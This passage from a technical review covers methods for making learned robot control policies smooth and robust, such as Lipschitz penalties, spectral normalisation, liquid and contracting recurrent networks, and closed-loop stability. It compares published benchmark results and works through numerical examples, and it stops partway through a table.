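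Kobayashi started with a strict limit for each neighbourhood. However, the right limits are unknown in advance, and computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. L2C2 therefore also uses a penalty. In four noisy simulated tasks, it performed at least as well as earlier methods.

Later work found that the original L2C2 barely smoothed the policy. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace this to three faults. One is the weighting, which should favour samples close to s. L2C2 measures distance by the largest absolute component of u, which averages n/(n + 1) for n inputs. For 48 inputs the average is 0.98, so nearly every sample counts as distant and gets nearly the minimum weight. The redesign rescales the distance to raise the average weight.

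Another fault is the use of the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1, to measure the difference between policies. When two outputs differ greatly, which is when the policy most needs smoothing, the distance is nearly flat and provides almost no gradient for training. The redesign uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.

Finally, the original averages the penalty over a batch of samples, although a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair. The redesign replaces the average with

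T ln Σᵢ exp(pᵢ/T),

where pᵢ is the weighted penalty for sample i and T is the batch average. For example, if two samples have penalties of 0 and 2, then T = 1, and the second sample gets 88 per cent of the weight in the update instead of half.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the redesign on three simulated tasks with two algorithms and noisy observations, training each combination 20 times. The redesign made the policy smoother in all six and raised the return in five. Correcting only one fault made little difference. On Ant, where the goal is speed, stronger smoothing reduced the return.

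The gradient penalty did not reliably smooth the policies in these tests, and on a double pendulum it caused jitter with one algorithm. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute this to the tiny neighbourhood the penalty covers. However, they set its weight to only 0.00001 to keep training stable on the pendulum. That is 1/200 of the weight Chen and colleagues preferred, so the comparison may understate what the gradient penalty can do.

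They also trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to follow velocity commands. The real robot used less joint torque and energy with the redesigned penalty than without it, and its tracking error was about the same. In a harsher demonstration, they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed. The robot fell with the ordinary policy but stayed up with the smoothed one.

### Multiplying the layers

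To obtain an actual bound, a designer can use the network's structure. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function. Common activation functions, such as tanh, have a slope of at most 1. The layer therefore stretches the difference between two inputs by at most ‖W‖, and a network of L layers satisfies

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

For ten layers, each of norm 1.5, the bound is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. An input error of 0.01 then changes the action by at most 0.58.

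The true constant may be far smaller, because it can equal the product only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose odd-numbered layers multiply the first component by 1.5 and the second by 0.1, while even-numbered layers do the reverse. Every layer has norm 1.5, so the bound is still 58. But each pair of layers multiplies both components by 0.15, so the true constant is at most 0.15⁵, or about 0.00008.

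Spectral normalisation controls this product by dividing each weight matrix by its norm, so that every layer has norm 1 and the product is also 1. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applied it to humanoid walking in place of the gradient penalty. This reduces the memory needed for training, because the gradient penalty requires differentiating a derivative at each update. Memory matters because such training usually simulates thousands of robots at once on one graphics card. Performance was comparable to that with the gradient penalty, in simulation and on a real humanoid.

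A bound of 1 applies to the inputs in the units the network receives. Designers often divide each sensor reading by its standard deviation first. If that deviation is 0.01, a slope of 1 with respect to the scaled input is a slope of 100 with respect to the raw reading. The product also overestimates the true constant, so holding it at 1 can force the real slope well below 1 and rule out policies whose true constant is within the limit.

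### Tighter bounds by construction

Analysing all the layers together with a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices, gives a tighter bound. This works for checking a finished network, but training under such a bound is harder because the permitted weights form a complicated set that a gradient step can easily leave.

*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) builds the Lipschitz bound into the network's parameters, so training needs no penalty or correction to enforce it. For example, to keep a single slope w between −γ and γ, a designer can write w = γ tanh(v) and train v, because every value of v gives a permitted slope. The paper gives a corresponding formula for whole networks. Any values of the free parameters yield a network that satisfies the bound, and the formula can represent every network for which the semidefinite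 program proves the bound.

Barbara and colleagues, whose bounded policies kept a delayed pendulum upright, also tested jointly bounded networks on the video game Pong, against networks built from Cayley layers, which each have norm at most 1. The jointly bounded networks were far better at bounds below 20. At a bound of 10, they withstood all three kinds of input disturbance better than any other policy tested, and they averaged 19.6 points out of 21 without disturbance. Barbara and colleagues credit the wider choice of networks that the joint bound allows. However, a Pong player picks from a few discrete moves, so the bound limits how much the network's scores for those moves change with the input but doesn't prevent the chosen move from switching.

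### Rescaling and filtering inside the network

One global bound applies equally to states that need quick reactions and states that do not. Song and colleagues designed LipsNet to let the slope vary. Its output is

y = K(x) f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

where f is an ordinary network, ‖∇f(x)‖ is the norm of its Jacobian at the input x, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A second, smaller network produces K(x), and training penalises large values of K. If f(x) = 100x, the division removes the factor of 100 and leaves y ≈ Kx. Training can then raise K where the task rewards a sharp response and lower it elsewhere.

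K equals the slope only where K is constant and f is linear. Elsewhere, the divisor changes with x, which also affects the slope. For example, if f(x) = sin x and K = 1, then y is close to tan x for x between 0 and π/2, and its slope is about 100 where cos x = 0.1. K therefore influences the slope but does not bound it. The design also has to compute a Jacobian at every control step, including on the finished robot. Kobayashi and Yamanaka exclude the design from their comparison because this computation can interfere with real-time control.

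LipsNet++, its successor, treats noise and sensitivity separately. As Song and colleagues describe it, the first layer splits the observations into frequencies and multiplies them by trainable factors that keep the useful frequencies and suppress those that are mostly noise. The second layer maps the filtered observations to actions, and training penalises its Jacobian. In the earlier noise term, ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖, the penalty reduces ‖J‖ and the filter reduces ‖dε/dt‖.

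A filter inside the network avoids a problem with the more common method of filtering the actions afterwards. Christmann and colleagues point out that an action filter has memory, so the same command can have different effects depending on earlier commands. A policy that does not observe those earlier commands cannot learn to compensate for them, and its raw outputs may oscillate even more.

### Why one number for all directions is crude

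A single bound treats every change in input alike, but the robot may need to react strongly in one direction and weakly in another. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, show this with stiffness, which measures how strongly a joint resists being pushed. Their policy outputs target joint positions, and a simple low-level controller applies a torque proportional to the distance from the target, with gain K_p. When something pushes a joint, the policy observes the new position and moves the target. The effective stiffness is therefore

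K_eq = K_p(I − αJ),

where J is the policy's Jacobian with respect to joint positions, I is the identity matrix and α is a fixed factor that scales actions into target positions, here 0.25.

Suppose a joint has K_p = 100. If J = 0, the target stays put and the stiffness is 100. If J = 2, the target moves with the push and the stiffness falls to 50. If J = −2, the target moves against the push and the stiffness rises to 150. A bound of 2 on the size of J permits all three cases. Tightening the bound to zero fixes the stiffness at 100, so the policy can no longer make the joint softer than its low-level controller, which requires a positive J.

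He and Nakamura therefore start from a physical limit. For example, the designer can set a low horizontal stiffness limit for the robot's centre of mass and a much higher vertical one. The method uses the robot's geometry to convert these into a direction-dependent limit on joint stiffness. Training then adds a penalty that is zero while K_eq stays within the limit in every direction and grows with the square of any excess.

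In simulation, a policy with a single bound of 2 responded to a blow about as stiffly as one trained with high stiffness limits, and a smaller bound made the robot unstable. The directional method produced softer responses but did not strictly enforce its limits. The measured hand stiffness was about 400 newtons per metre when the limit was 200, and about 1,000 when the limit was 1,000.

In walking tests, the directional policies had less action jitter than the policy with a single bound, but more jitter in joint velocity.

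He and Nakamura tested the directional method on a real Unitree G1 humanoid by dropping a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to the robot's hand. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds with the baseline. However, they had removed the baseline's penalty on action jitter and cut related reward terms to a tenth, and they report no real-robot results for the single bound. The trial therefore shows that the method works on hardware, but not that directional limits perform better than a well-tuned alternative. The method also does not limit sensitivity to joint velocities.

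### The 2024 benchmark and what later tests changed

Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods on eight simulated tasks, training each with PPO nine times. Two of the methods were their own combinations of LipsNet with CAPS or L2C2. They measured oscillation in the actions, not the policy's slope, so the benchmark does not test whether any bound holds.

Local spectral normalisation rescales only the output layer. Liu-Lipschitz gives each layer a trainable bound and penalises the product of those bounds. Each cell in the table below gives the return, then the smoothness score (lower is smoother). ShadowHand is a simulated hand that turns a cube, and Handstand requires a four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs.

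| Method | Ant | ShadowHand | Handstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 833 / 1.94 | 5,025 / 1.82 | 3.37 / 0.64 |
| CAPS | 1,027 / 1.11 | 4,421 / 1.63 | 3.35 / 0.63 |
| L2C2 | 791 / 1.49 | 5,190 / 1.64 | 3.41 / 0.56 |
| Local spectral normalisation | 1,108 / 0.70 | 166 / 0.09 | 3.37 / 0.58 |
| Liu-Lipschitz | 137 / 1.07 | 1,213 / 1.28 | 3.38 / 0.60 |
| LipsNet | 959 / 1.38 | 4,784 / 1.77 | 3.40 / 0.55 |
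| LipsNet + L2C2 | 1,684 / 0.87 | 4,913 / 1.57 | 3.45 / 0.46 |

Methods that restrict layer norms often produced the smoothest policies, but sometimes because the policy had stopped doing the task. On ShadowHand, local spectral normalisation cut the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by 95 per cent and the return by 97 per cent.

Christmann and colleagues recommend L2C2 or its combination with LipsNet. They report that the combination improved smoothness by 26.8 per cent on average and reduced return by at most 2.8 per cent. Those figures leave out Ant and LunarLander, because results there varied widely between methods. On LunarLander, the combination's return was −281, against 170 without smoothing.

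The methods were also tested on a real four-legged robot, where the differences were smaller. All the policies for deployment were trained in simulations with varied masses, friction and sensor noise, and this variation alone made their actions much smoother. L2C2 and the combined method still did best. When someone lifted the robot or flipped it over, ordinary policies produced bursts of high-frequency commands, while the combined method kept the robot still until it was upright again.

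In later work, Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that L2C2's policy term did almost nothing in their own tests. They suggest that L2C2's good results in the benchmark came indirectly, from smoothing the critic. This fits the evidence from PAVE, which smooths policies by regularising only the critic.

The benchmark also gave a limited picture of spectral normalisation. Rescaling only the output layer does not bound the network's Lipschitz constant, because the weights in earlier layers can still grow. Shin and colleagues showed that a humanoid policy can walk with every layer normalised, although walking is a different task from turning a cube. LipsNet++ appeared after the benchmark. In Ahn and colleagues' tests at matched smoothness, it lost more return than a temporal penalty when smoothing was strong.

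The benchmark also predates the gradient penalty, and a recent test weakens the case that the penalty can replace smoothness rewards. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a simulated Unitree G1, using rewards that penalised both changes in action and changes in those changes. Upper-body smoothness was similar, with average action rates of 1.76 radians per second for the gradient penalty and 1.72 for the rewards. The gradient penalty gave rougher lower-body motion, with a rate of 8.75 compared with 5.92 for the rewards, and a lower return for following velocity commands, at 30.73 compared with 36.02.

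Panchal and colleagues argue that a humanoid's legs must react quickly to the ground while its arms stay steady, so the two need different limits. Their method, DeCap, limits physical quantities instead of the policy's slope. It allows joint accelerations of up to 600 radians per second squared in the lower body but only 20 in the upper body. As a joint nears its limit, training treats the episode as increasingly likely to end, which lowers the policy's expected future reward. In simulation, DeCap lowered the action rates to 0.65 in the upper body and 5.02 in the lower, with a return of 35.00. On the real robot, the upper-body action rate was 0.10 with DeCap and 0.25 with smoothness rewards, while the lower-body rate was almost the same, at 1.03 and 1.04 respectively.

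## Smoothness of the internal state

Most of the methods so far treat an action as a function of the current observation, or of a fixed window of recent ones. Many learned controllers also carry an internal state, or memory, from one step to the next. A memory lets the policy estimate things that no single reading contains, such as speed from a series of positions. At each step the policy updates its memory h with the new observation o, then reads the action from the memory:

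hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), aₜ = G(hₜ).

The slope of aₜ with respect to oₜ now measures only the immediate effect of a reading. A bad reading also changes hₜ, which affects hₜ₊₁ and every later action. A policy can have a small slope at each step and still build up a large error over a hundred steps.

### Three demands on a memory

A designer might want the memory hₜ to change little at each step, so that ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ stays small. This applies temporal smoothness to the memory instead of the action.

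Contraction is a different demand. It compares two copies of a network that receive the same observations but start with different memories. As Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) define it in *R2DN*, the network contracts if

‖hₜᵃ − hₜᵇ‖ ≤ K αᵗ ‖h₀ᵃ − h₀ᵇ‖

for some α below 1. The constant K allows the gap to grow for a while before it shrinks. A contracting network forgets its starting point exponentially fast.

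A policy has a bounded response to input if, when two copies of it start with the same memory but receive different observations, the difference between their outputs over any period is at most γ times the difference between their inputs. Each difference is measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences over that period. This extends the Lipschitz bound from single inputs to whole sequences.

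A network can meet some of these demands and fail others:

- The memory hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + 0.01oₜ changes little per step if the readings are moderate. But it never forgets its start, and a constant sensor error makes it drift without limit.
- The memory hₜ = 0.1hₜ₋₁ + 100oₜ forgets 90 per cent of its start at every step, but it multiplies sensor noise a hundredfold.
- The memory hₜ = hₜ₋₁ ignores its readings, so they cannot disturb it, but it keeps any initial error for ever.

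Contraction does help to limit the response to input. Marino, Pacchierotti and Robuffo Giordano (2024), in *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control*, use an inequality that contains both effects. Without a term for changing links between robots, it is

‖h₁(t) − h₂(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ct) ‖h₁(0) − h₂(0)‖ + (ℓ/c)(1 − e^(−ct)) · D,

where D is the largest difference between the two inputs so far, c is the contraction rate, and ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the memory's rate of change with respect to the input. The lasting effect of a sensor error is at most ℓ/c times its size. Faster forgetting lowers this limit, but a large ℓ can still make it useless.

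A penalty on ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖² during training would directly limit how much the internal state changes per step, much as CAPS limits changes in action. However, the scale of h is arbitrary, so training can often cut the penalty by three-quarters without changing any action, by halving every entry of h and doubling the weights applied to it.

### A memory that keeps nine-tenths of itself

The simplest useful memory is a running average:

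hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + 0.1oₜ.

It meets all three demands. Each step moves the memory a tenth of the way towards the new reading, so the gap between two copies shrinks by 10 per cent a step, and less than a tenth of it remains after 22 steps. A constant sensor error eventually shifts the memory by the size of that error, so γ = 1.

If each reading carries independent noise with variance v, the memory's noise variance V settles at a value satisfying V = 0.81V + 0.01v, which gives V = v/19. The memory therefore passes about 5 per cent of the noise variance, or 23 per cent of the standard deviation.

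The price is delay. Let the reading rise by 1 at every step, so that oₜ = t, and suppose the memory trails by d steps, so that hₜ = t − d. Then

t − d = 0.9(t − 1 − d) + 0.1t,

which gives d = 9. At 100 steps a second, the memory is 0.09 seconds behind, and a delay of that size can destabilise an unstable plant.

If a memory keeps a fraction α of its previous value, the same derivation gives a noise variance of (1 − α)/(1 + α) and a lag of α/(1 − α).

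| Fraction kept | Noise variance passed | Lag on a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 99 steps |

No fixed fraction gives both low noise and a short lag, so recurrent networks learn to vary the fraction with the situation. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design, does this with learned gates. But it guarantees neither contraction nor a bounded response, as Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026) note in *BoBDeLaN*.

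### Liquid networks

Liquid time-constant networks describe the memory with a differential equation. For one neuron with state x and input I, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, write

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A,

where τ and A are constants that training sets, and f is a small network whose output is never negative. Rearranging gives

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I)(A − x).

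The first term pulls x towards 0 and the second pulls it towards A, so once x is between 0 and A, it stays there, however large the input. With several incoming connections, each with its own A, the range runs from the lowest to the highest of 0 and the A values.

The input controls how quickly the neuron moves toward its resting point, and the word "liquid" refers to this variation in speed. The neuron's effective time constant, roughly the time it takes to cover two-thirds of the distance to its resting point, is τ/(1 + τf). If τ is 1 second and f is 0, the time constant is 1 second. If a new input raises f to 9, the time constant falls to 0.1 seconds and the resting point moves to 0.9A.

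A computer must solve the equation in steps of some length Δ. Hasani and colleagues use the update

x(t + Δ) = [x(t) + Δ f A] / [1 + Δ/τ + Δ f].

This is a weighted average of x(t), 0 and A, with weights 1, Δ/τ and Δf. The computed state therefore stays in range for any step length.

Boundedness is weaker than contraction. Take τ = 1 and A = 1, and let f jump from nearly 0 to nearly 9 as x passes 0.5. A neuron that starts near 0 stays there because f is tiny, while one that starts near 0.9 stays near 0.9. Both states are bounded, but they never converge, even under the same input. Marino and colleagues give a condition on the weights that rules this out in a liquid-type network. Roughly, the terms that pull the memory back to rest must outweigh the connections through which the memory changes its own speed.

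Solving a differential equation at every control step is slow. Closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs) replace it with a direct formula,

x(t) = σ(−f t) g + [1 − σ(−f t)] h,

where f, g and h are now three network outputs computed from the memory and the input, t is elapsed time, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When f is positive, the state moves from a blend of g and h towards h as time passes. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, a 2025 comparison of liquid and ordinary recurrent networks, lists later variants that combine the idea with other sequence models.

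### Drone flights in unfamiliar places

The best-known evidence for liquid policies comes from *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023). Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained drones by behaviour cloning to fly to a target using only camera images. A human pilot recorded the training flights in a wood. The team added synthetic approaches, made by cropping still images progressively closer around the target, and varied the brightness, contrast and colour.

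Every network had the same image-processing layers, followed by one of six kinds of memory. Two were liquid, one using the differential equation and the other the closed form. Two others, GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN, also run in continuous time. The last two were an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies sliding filters to a stretch of past inputs.

Each flight began about 10 metres from a red camping chair. To succeed, the drone had to settle within 2 metres of the chair and keep it in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. Each network flew 40 times in each of four places. The patio also contained other chairs, some of them red.

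| Successes in 40 flights | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, closed form | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| Liquid, differential equation | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The closed-form network also did best from further away, reaching the chair in 9 of 10 flights from 20 metres and 2 of 10 from 30 metres. The LSTM failed every time at both distances. In a course with three targets and several decoys, the closed-form network completed 70 per cent of its 20 runs, compared with 30 per cent for the LSTM.

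The table reported by Chahine and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that this level of robustness was exclusive to liquid networks. On the lawn, the LSTM succeeded in 25 flights and the liquid network with the differential equation in 23. The team also selected one final model per design for testing, so luck in training may account for some of the differences.

They attribute the result to the form of the liquid equations, which they argue lets a network capture what causes the right action and ignore the scenery. That form alone is not enough to explain the result, because both liquid networks have it and only one beat the LSTM on the lawn.

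A smooth policy is not necessarily robust, because it can respond very little to changes in an image and still fly steadily towards the wrong object. An offline test replayed recorded flights with altered images and measured how far each network's predicted path moved. The closed-form network's path moved least, and the LSTM's was among the steadiest of the rest. In real flights, though, the LSTM often lost the target in new places.

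Several of the same researchers later trained liquid policies in a photorealistic indoor simulator and flew them outdoors past several targets (Quach, Chahine and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*). Success with liquid networks supports the claim that they are robust, but it cannot show that other networks are not.

### Irregular time steps

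Continuous-time networks have an advantage when sensor readings arrive irregularly, because their equations include elapsed time. Liquid networks share this advantage with other continuous-time networks. *Multiscale Sensor Fusion and Continuous Control with Neural CDEs* (Singh, McCann Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) used a different kind of differential equation, in which changes in the sensor readings drive the memory. On simulated tasks such as swinging a ball into a cup, its policy beat several alternatives when camera images became sparse.

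Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, adapted the closed-form liquid design to drones that avoid obstacles with a laser scanner. Their memory follows

dh/dt = ω(κ − h) − λh.

The network computes a target κ, a speed ω at which the memory approaches the target, and a forgetting rate λ that pulls the memory towards zero. If these three stay constant during a step of length Δt, the exact solution is

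hₖ₊₁ = αhₖ + (1 − α) · ω/(ω + λ) · κ, with α = exp(−(ω + λ)Δt).

This is the running average again, except that the fraction kept, α, now depends on elapsed time. Suppose the network keeps 0.9 of its memory per step at 30 steps a second. If the computer slows to 5 steps a second, each step lasts six times as long, so α falls to 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If α stayed at 0.9, the network would still lag a ramp by nine steps, but that lag would grow from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds.

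Huang and colleagues tested this in a simulated field of obstacles at 4 metres a second, with policies trained at a fixed 30 hertz. One version of their network assumed a 30-hertz step regardless of the actual interval. In the two tests with alternating rates, the laser data also refreshed only every third step.

| Successes in 20 flights | LNN-Fly | LNN-Fly, fixed step | Standard CfC | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
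| Steady 30 Hz | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Steady 5 Hz | 12 | 5 | 10 | Failed |
| Alternating 30 and 8 Hz | 17 | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Alternating 30 and 5 Hz | 14 | 7 | 14 | Failed |

Using the true time step made a large difference. The new equation performed much like a standard CfC, and the two tied in the hardest alternating test. The LSTM did much worse, but its design assumes a constant time step, so the result may reflect missing timing information more than the LSTM's memory. Removing the forgetting rate in training kept most of the safety but made the drone much slower.

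The policy also flew a real drone without further training. It reached 4 metres a second in a forest and completed 20 indoor flights at 2 metres a second without a collision.

Huang and colleagues describe the memory as contracting towards its target, but they do not prove contraction in the sense defined above. Because the target κ depends on the memory itself, two copies of the memory can move apart. If κ = 2h and λ = 0, the update becomes hₖ₊₁ = (2 − α)hₖ, so with α = 0.9 the gap between the copies grows by 10 per cent a step.

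### Contraction by construction

A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) contracts whatever weights training finds. Without its constant terms, it computes

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ, wₜ = σ(D wₜ + C xₜ + E uₜ),

where x is the memory, u the input, w the output of a nonlinear layer, and σ an activation function whose slope lies between 0 and 1. Because w appears on both sides of its equation, the network has to solve for it at each step. The solution is the equilibrium in the name.

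The scalar case with D = 0 shows how the guarantee works. When two copies of the network receive the same input, each step multiplies the gap between their memories by A + sB₁C, where s is between 0 and 1. If A = 0.5 and B₁C = 0.3, the factor is between 0.5 and 0.8, so the gap always shrinks. If B₁C = 0.6 instead, the factor can reach 1.1, and the guarantee fails. RENs impose a matrix version of this condition. As with the Lipschitz-bounded networks described earlier, a formula turns any values of the free parameters into permitted weights. The formula can also impose a chosen bound γ on the response to input.

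Solving for w at every step makes RENs slow. The R2DN design sets D to zero and replaces σ with a whole feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. It keeps both guarantees, performs similarly, and trains and runs up to ten times faster. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses RENs for flight control, and *React to Surprises* (2025) uses them in feedback controllers that are stable by design.

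Schulze and colleagues tested the guarantees on a robot arm that lifts unknown loads. A REN reads recent joint positions, velocities and torque errors and produces a short vector, the context, that describes the load. A model-based controller uses the context to plan torques. Before reaching the REN, the readings pass through two running averages in sequence, each of which keeps about 0.78 of its previous value at each step, with 50 steps a second. Together, the averages reduce a 5-hertz disturbance to 14 per cent of its original size. The REN has a response bound of 0.5, so in the long run the disturbance can change the context by at most about 7 per cent of that original size, in the network's scaled units.

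One experiment compared the REN with an LSTM behind the same filter. A real arm picked up 3 kg and 2 kg dumbbells, first normally and then with artificial 5 Hz and 10 Hz disturbances in the torque readings. Velocity error is reported relative to the same controller without a learned correction.

| Measure | REN | REN, disturbed | LSTM | LSTM, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity error | 88% | 116% | 149% | 665% |
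| Rate of change of the context | 1.44 | 2.26 | 2.83 | 8.31 |

The REN's context changed more slowly even without the disturbance, although the design bounds only its response to input, not its change per step. In that case, however, the LSTM had the lower position error, at 45 per cent of the uncorrected controller's against 78 per cent for the REN. The experiment gives another example of a robust memory that is not liquid. The proof covers the context and, under a further assumption, the torque predictions along a fixed motion, but not the stability of the arm and controller together.

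### Contractive imitation policies

Contraction can also shape a robot's whole intended path. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, wanted a robot that starts away from the demonstrations to rejoin them quickly. Their definition is the continuous-time form of the earlier one:

‖zᵃ(t) − zᵇ(t)‖ ≤ K e^(−ct) ‖zᵃ(0) − zᵇ(0)‖.

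Here z is the internal state and c is the contraction rate, which can be set by the designer or learned during training. With K = 1 and c = 2 per second, 14 per cent of the initial gap remains after one second and 2 per cent after two.

The policy converts the robot's starting position into an initial internal state. A REN then moves that state forward in time without further input, and a linear map and a series of output layers turn each internal state into a planned position. The output layers are bijective (each output comes from exactly one input), so the policy can run them backwards to find the initial state whose planned position matches the robot's starting position.

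The output layers also preserve contraction. If the step from internal state to planned position stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and the step from starting position to initial state by at most a factor of M, then the gap between two planned paths is at most KLM e^(−ct) times the gap between their starting positions. This bound still decays at rate c, with only the constant changed.

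Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues compared the policy with behaviour cloning and two methods that guarantee arrival at the target. One of these, SNDS (*Globally Stable Neural Imitation Policies*; Abyaneh, Sosa Guzmán and Lin, 2024), trains an energy-like function alongside the policy and corrects any motion that would not lower the function's value. The robot must then reach the target eventually, but it may take a route unlike any demonstration.

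The tests used recorded handwriting and demonstrations from a simulated robot arm. New starting points were at most a tenth of the starting vector's length away from demonstrated ones.

| Mean squared error from new starts | Handwriting, 2 dimensions | Robot arm, 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 8.63 | 44.98 |
| SNDS | 2.73 | 6.88 |
| SDS-EF, another stable policy | 1.78 | 11.10 |
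| Contractive policy | 0.32 | 2.68 |

From the demonstrated starting points on the arm, the contractive policy and behaviour cloning had almost equal errors, 1.68 and 1.75, so the benefit of contraction was in recovery. The team also derived an upper bound on the average error from new starting points, 0.49 for handwriting and 2.91 for the arm. They estimated K by sampling, so these bounds are not guaranteed.

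The guarantee covers the path that the policy plans, but not the separate low-level controller that must make the robot follow it. Sensor readings affect the plan only through the starting position, so a push during the motion does not change the plan unless the policy restarts from the new position. The robot trials used a simulated arm and a simulated wheeled vehicle.

Contraction also removes differences that a task may need. When the arm demonstrations ended in different places, the policy converged to an average behaviour. That suits a task with one goal, but not one where the robot must remember which of two goals it started towards.

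### Steering the hidden state of a finished policy

The designs above require training a new network. *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (Lee, 2026) instead adjusts an already trained imitation policy while it runs. The policy is a Transformer network that processes the last ten observations together. Its "hidden state" is an intermediate result recomputed at every step, so it is not a memory in the sense used so far.

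Lee replayed the demonstrations through the policy and recorded the hidden states, which had 512 dimensions. On Square, a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, 29 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in these states. Noise can push the hidden state in directions where it hardly varied during the demonstrations. Steering reduces movement in those directions and leaves movement in the others mostly unchanged.

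The method first learns an invertible map from hidden states to new coordinates z, in which coordinate i has variance aᵢ across the demonstrations. It then replaces each zᵢ with the value r that minimises

½(r − zᵢ)² + ½βr²/aᵢ.

The first term penalises changing the coordinate, and the second penalises values that are unusual for the demonstrations. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = zᵢ · aᵢ/(aᵢ + β).

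With β = 0.3, a coordinate with variance 10 keeps 97 per cent of its value, while one with variance 0.03 keeps 9 per cent. The method maps the result back to a hidden state, and the policy's remaining layers compute the action.

Lee compared steering with a weighted average of up to five recent action predictions, with each weight half the one before. The table gives success rates with noisy observations, over 300 episodes per entry.

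| Task | Neither | Steering | Action averaging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 39.7% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| Transport | 37.3% | 41.0% | 56.3% | 62.0% |
| Can | 55.3% | 61.7% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Coffee | 67.0% | 73.0% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Steering raised success by 3.7 to 12.0 percentage points. Averaging raised it more on Square and Transport and less on Can, but reduced it on Coffee. Without noise, however, steering reduced success on Transport from 45 to 36 per cent.

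The test conditions favoured averaging because Lee drew new noise for all ten observations at every step, including those the policy had already seen, which made the noise independent from one prediction to the next. Under these conditions, a full five-step average leaves only about 35 per cent of the noise variance and lags a ramp signal by less than one step. Averaging would help much less with a sensor whose error drifts slowly.

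Another experiment suggests why steering did not help more. At every step on Square, Lee added the noise's effect to only some of the coordinates. The policy succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time when the 29 high-variance coordinates were disturbed, and 74.7 per cent when all the others were. Most of the harm therefore came through the high-variance coordinates, which the policy needs to choose its actions and which steering leaves almost unchanged.

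## Stability of the closed loop, and how it differs from smoothness

A policy's smoothness depends only on the network, but the stability of the closed loop also depends on the plant, because the same policy can stabilise one plant but not another. A plant whose state is a single number is enough to show how the two properties relate.

### A plant that needs a minimum response

Let x be the plant's distance from its target, and suppose that

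xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ.

Without any action, the distance grows by 20 per cent a step, much as a balancing robot's lean grows if its motors do nothing. The policy is uₜ = −k(xₜ + εₜ), where ε is observation noise, so its Lipschitz constant is k. Substituting the policy into the plant gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − k)xₜ − kεₜ.

Without noise, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − k. The state shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for k between 0.2 and 2.2. Below that range the correction is too small to offset the plant's growth, and above it the state overshoots zero and lands further from zero than it started.

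A policy with a Lipschitz bound below 0.2 therefore cannot stabilise the plant, even if the policy is nonlinear. Suppose two copies of the loop start a distance d apart and use the same policy, with bound γ. The plant alone would widen the gap to 1.2d, and the two actions differ by at most γd, so the new gap is at least (1.2 − γ)d. With γ = 0.1, the gap grows by at least 10 per cent a step, and a gap of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 49 steps.

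The minimum stabilising slope depends on the actuator's strength. If the plant were xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + 0.1uₜ, the stabilising slopes would lie between 2 and 22. Spectral normalisation with a bound of 1 would then exclude every stabilising policy, unless the designer rescaled the inputs or outputs.

### How noise spreads through the loop

Suppose the noise in each reading is independent, with variance v. The state's variance V settles where one step leaves it unchanged:

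V = (1.2 − k)²V + k²v, so V = k²v / (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

A similar calculation gives the mean squared change between successive actions as 2k²[(k − 0.2)V + (1 + k)v]. The table sets v = 1. If the sensor instead has a constant error of 1, the state's resting point shifts by k/(k − 0.2).

| k | State variance | Mean squared change in action | Shift from a constant sensor error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
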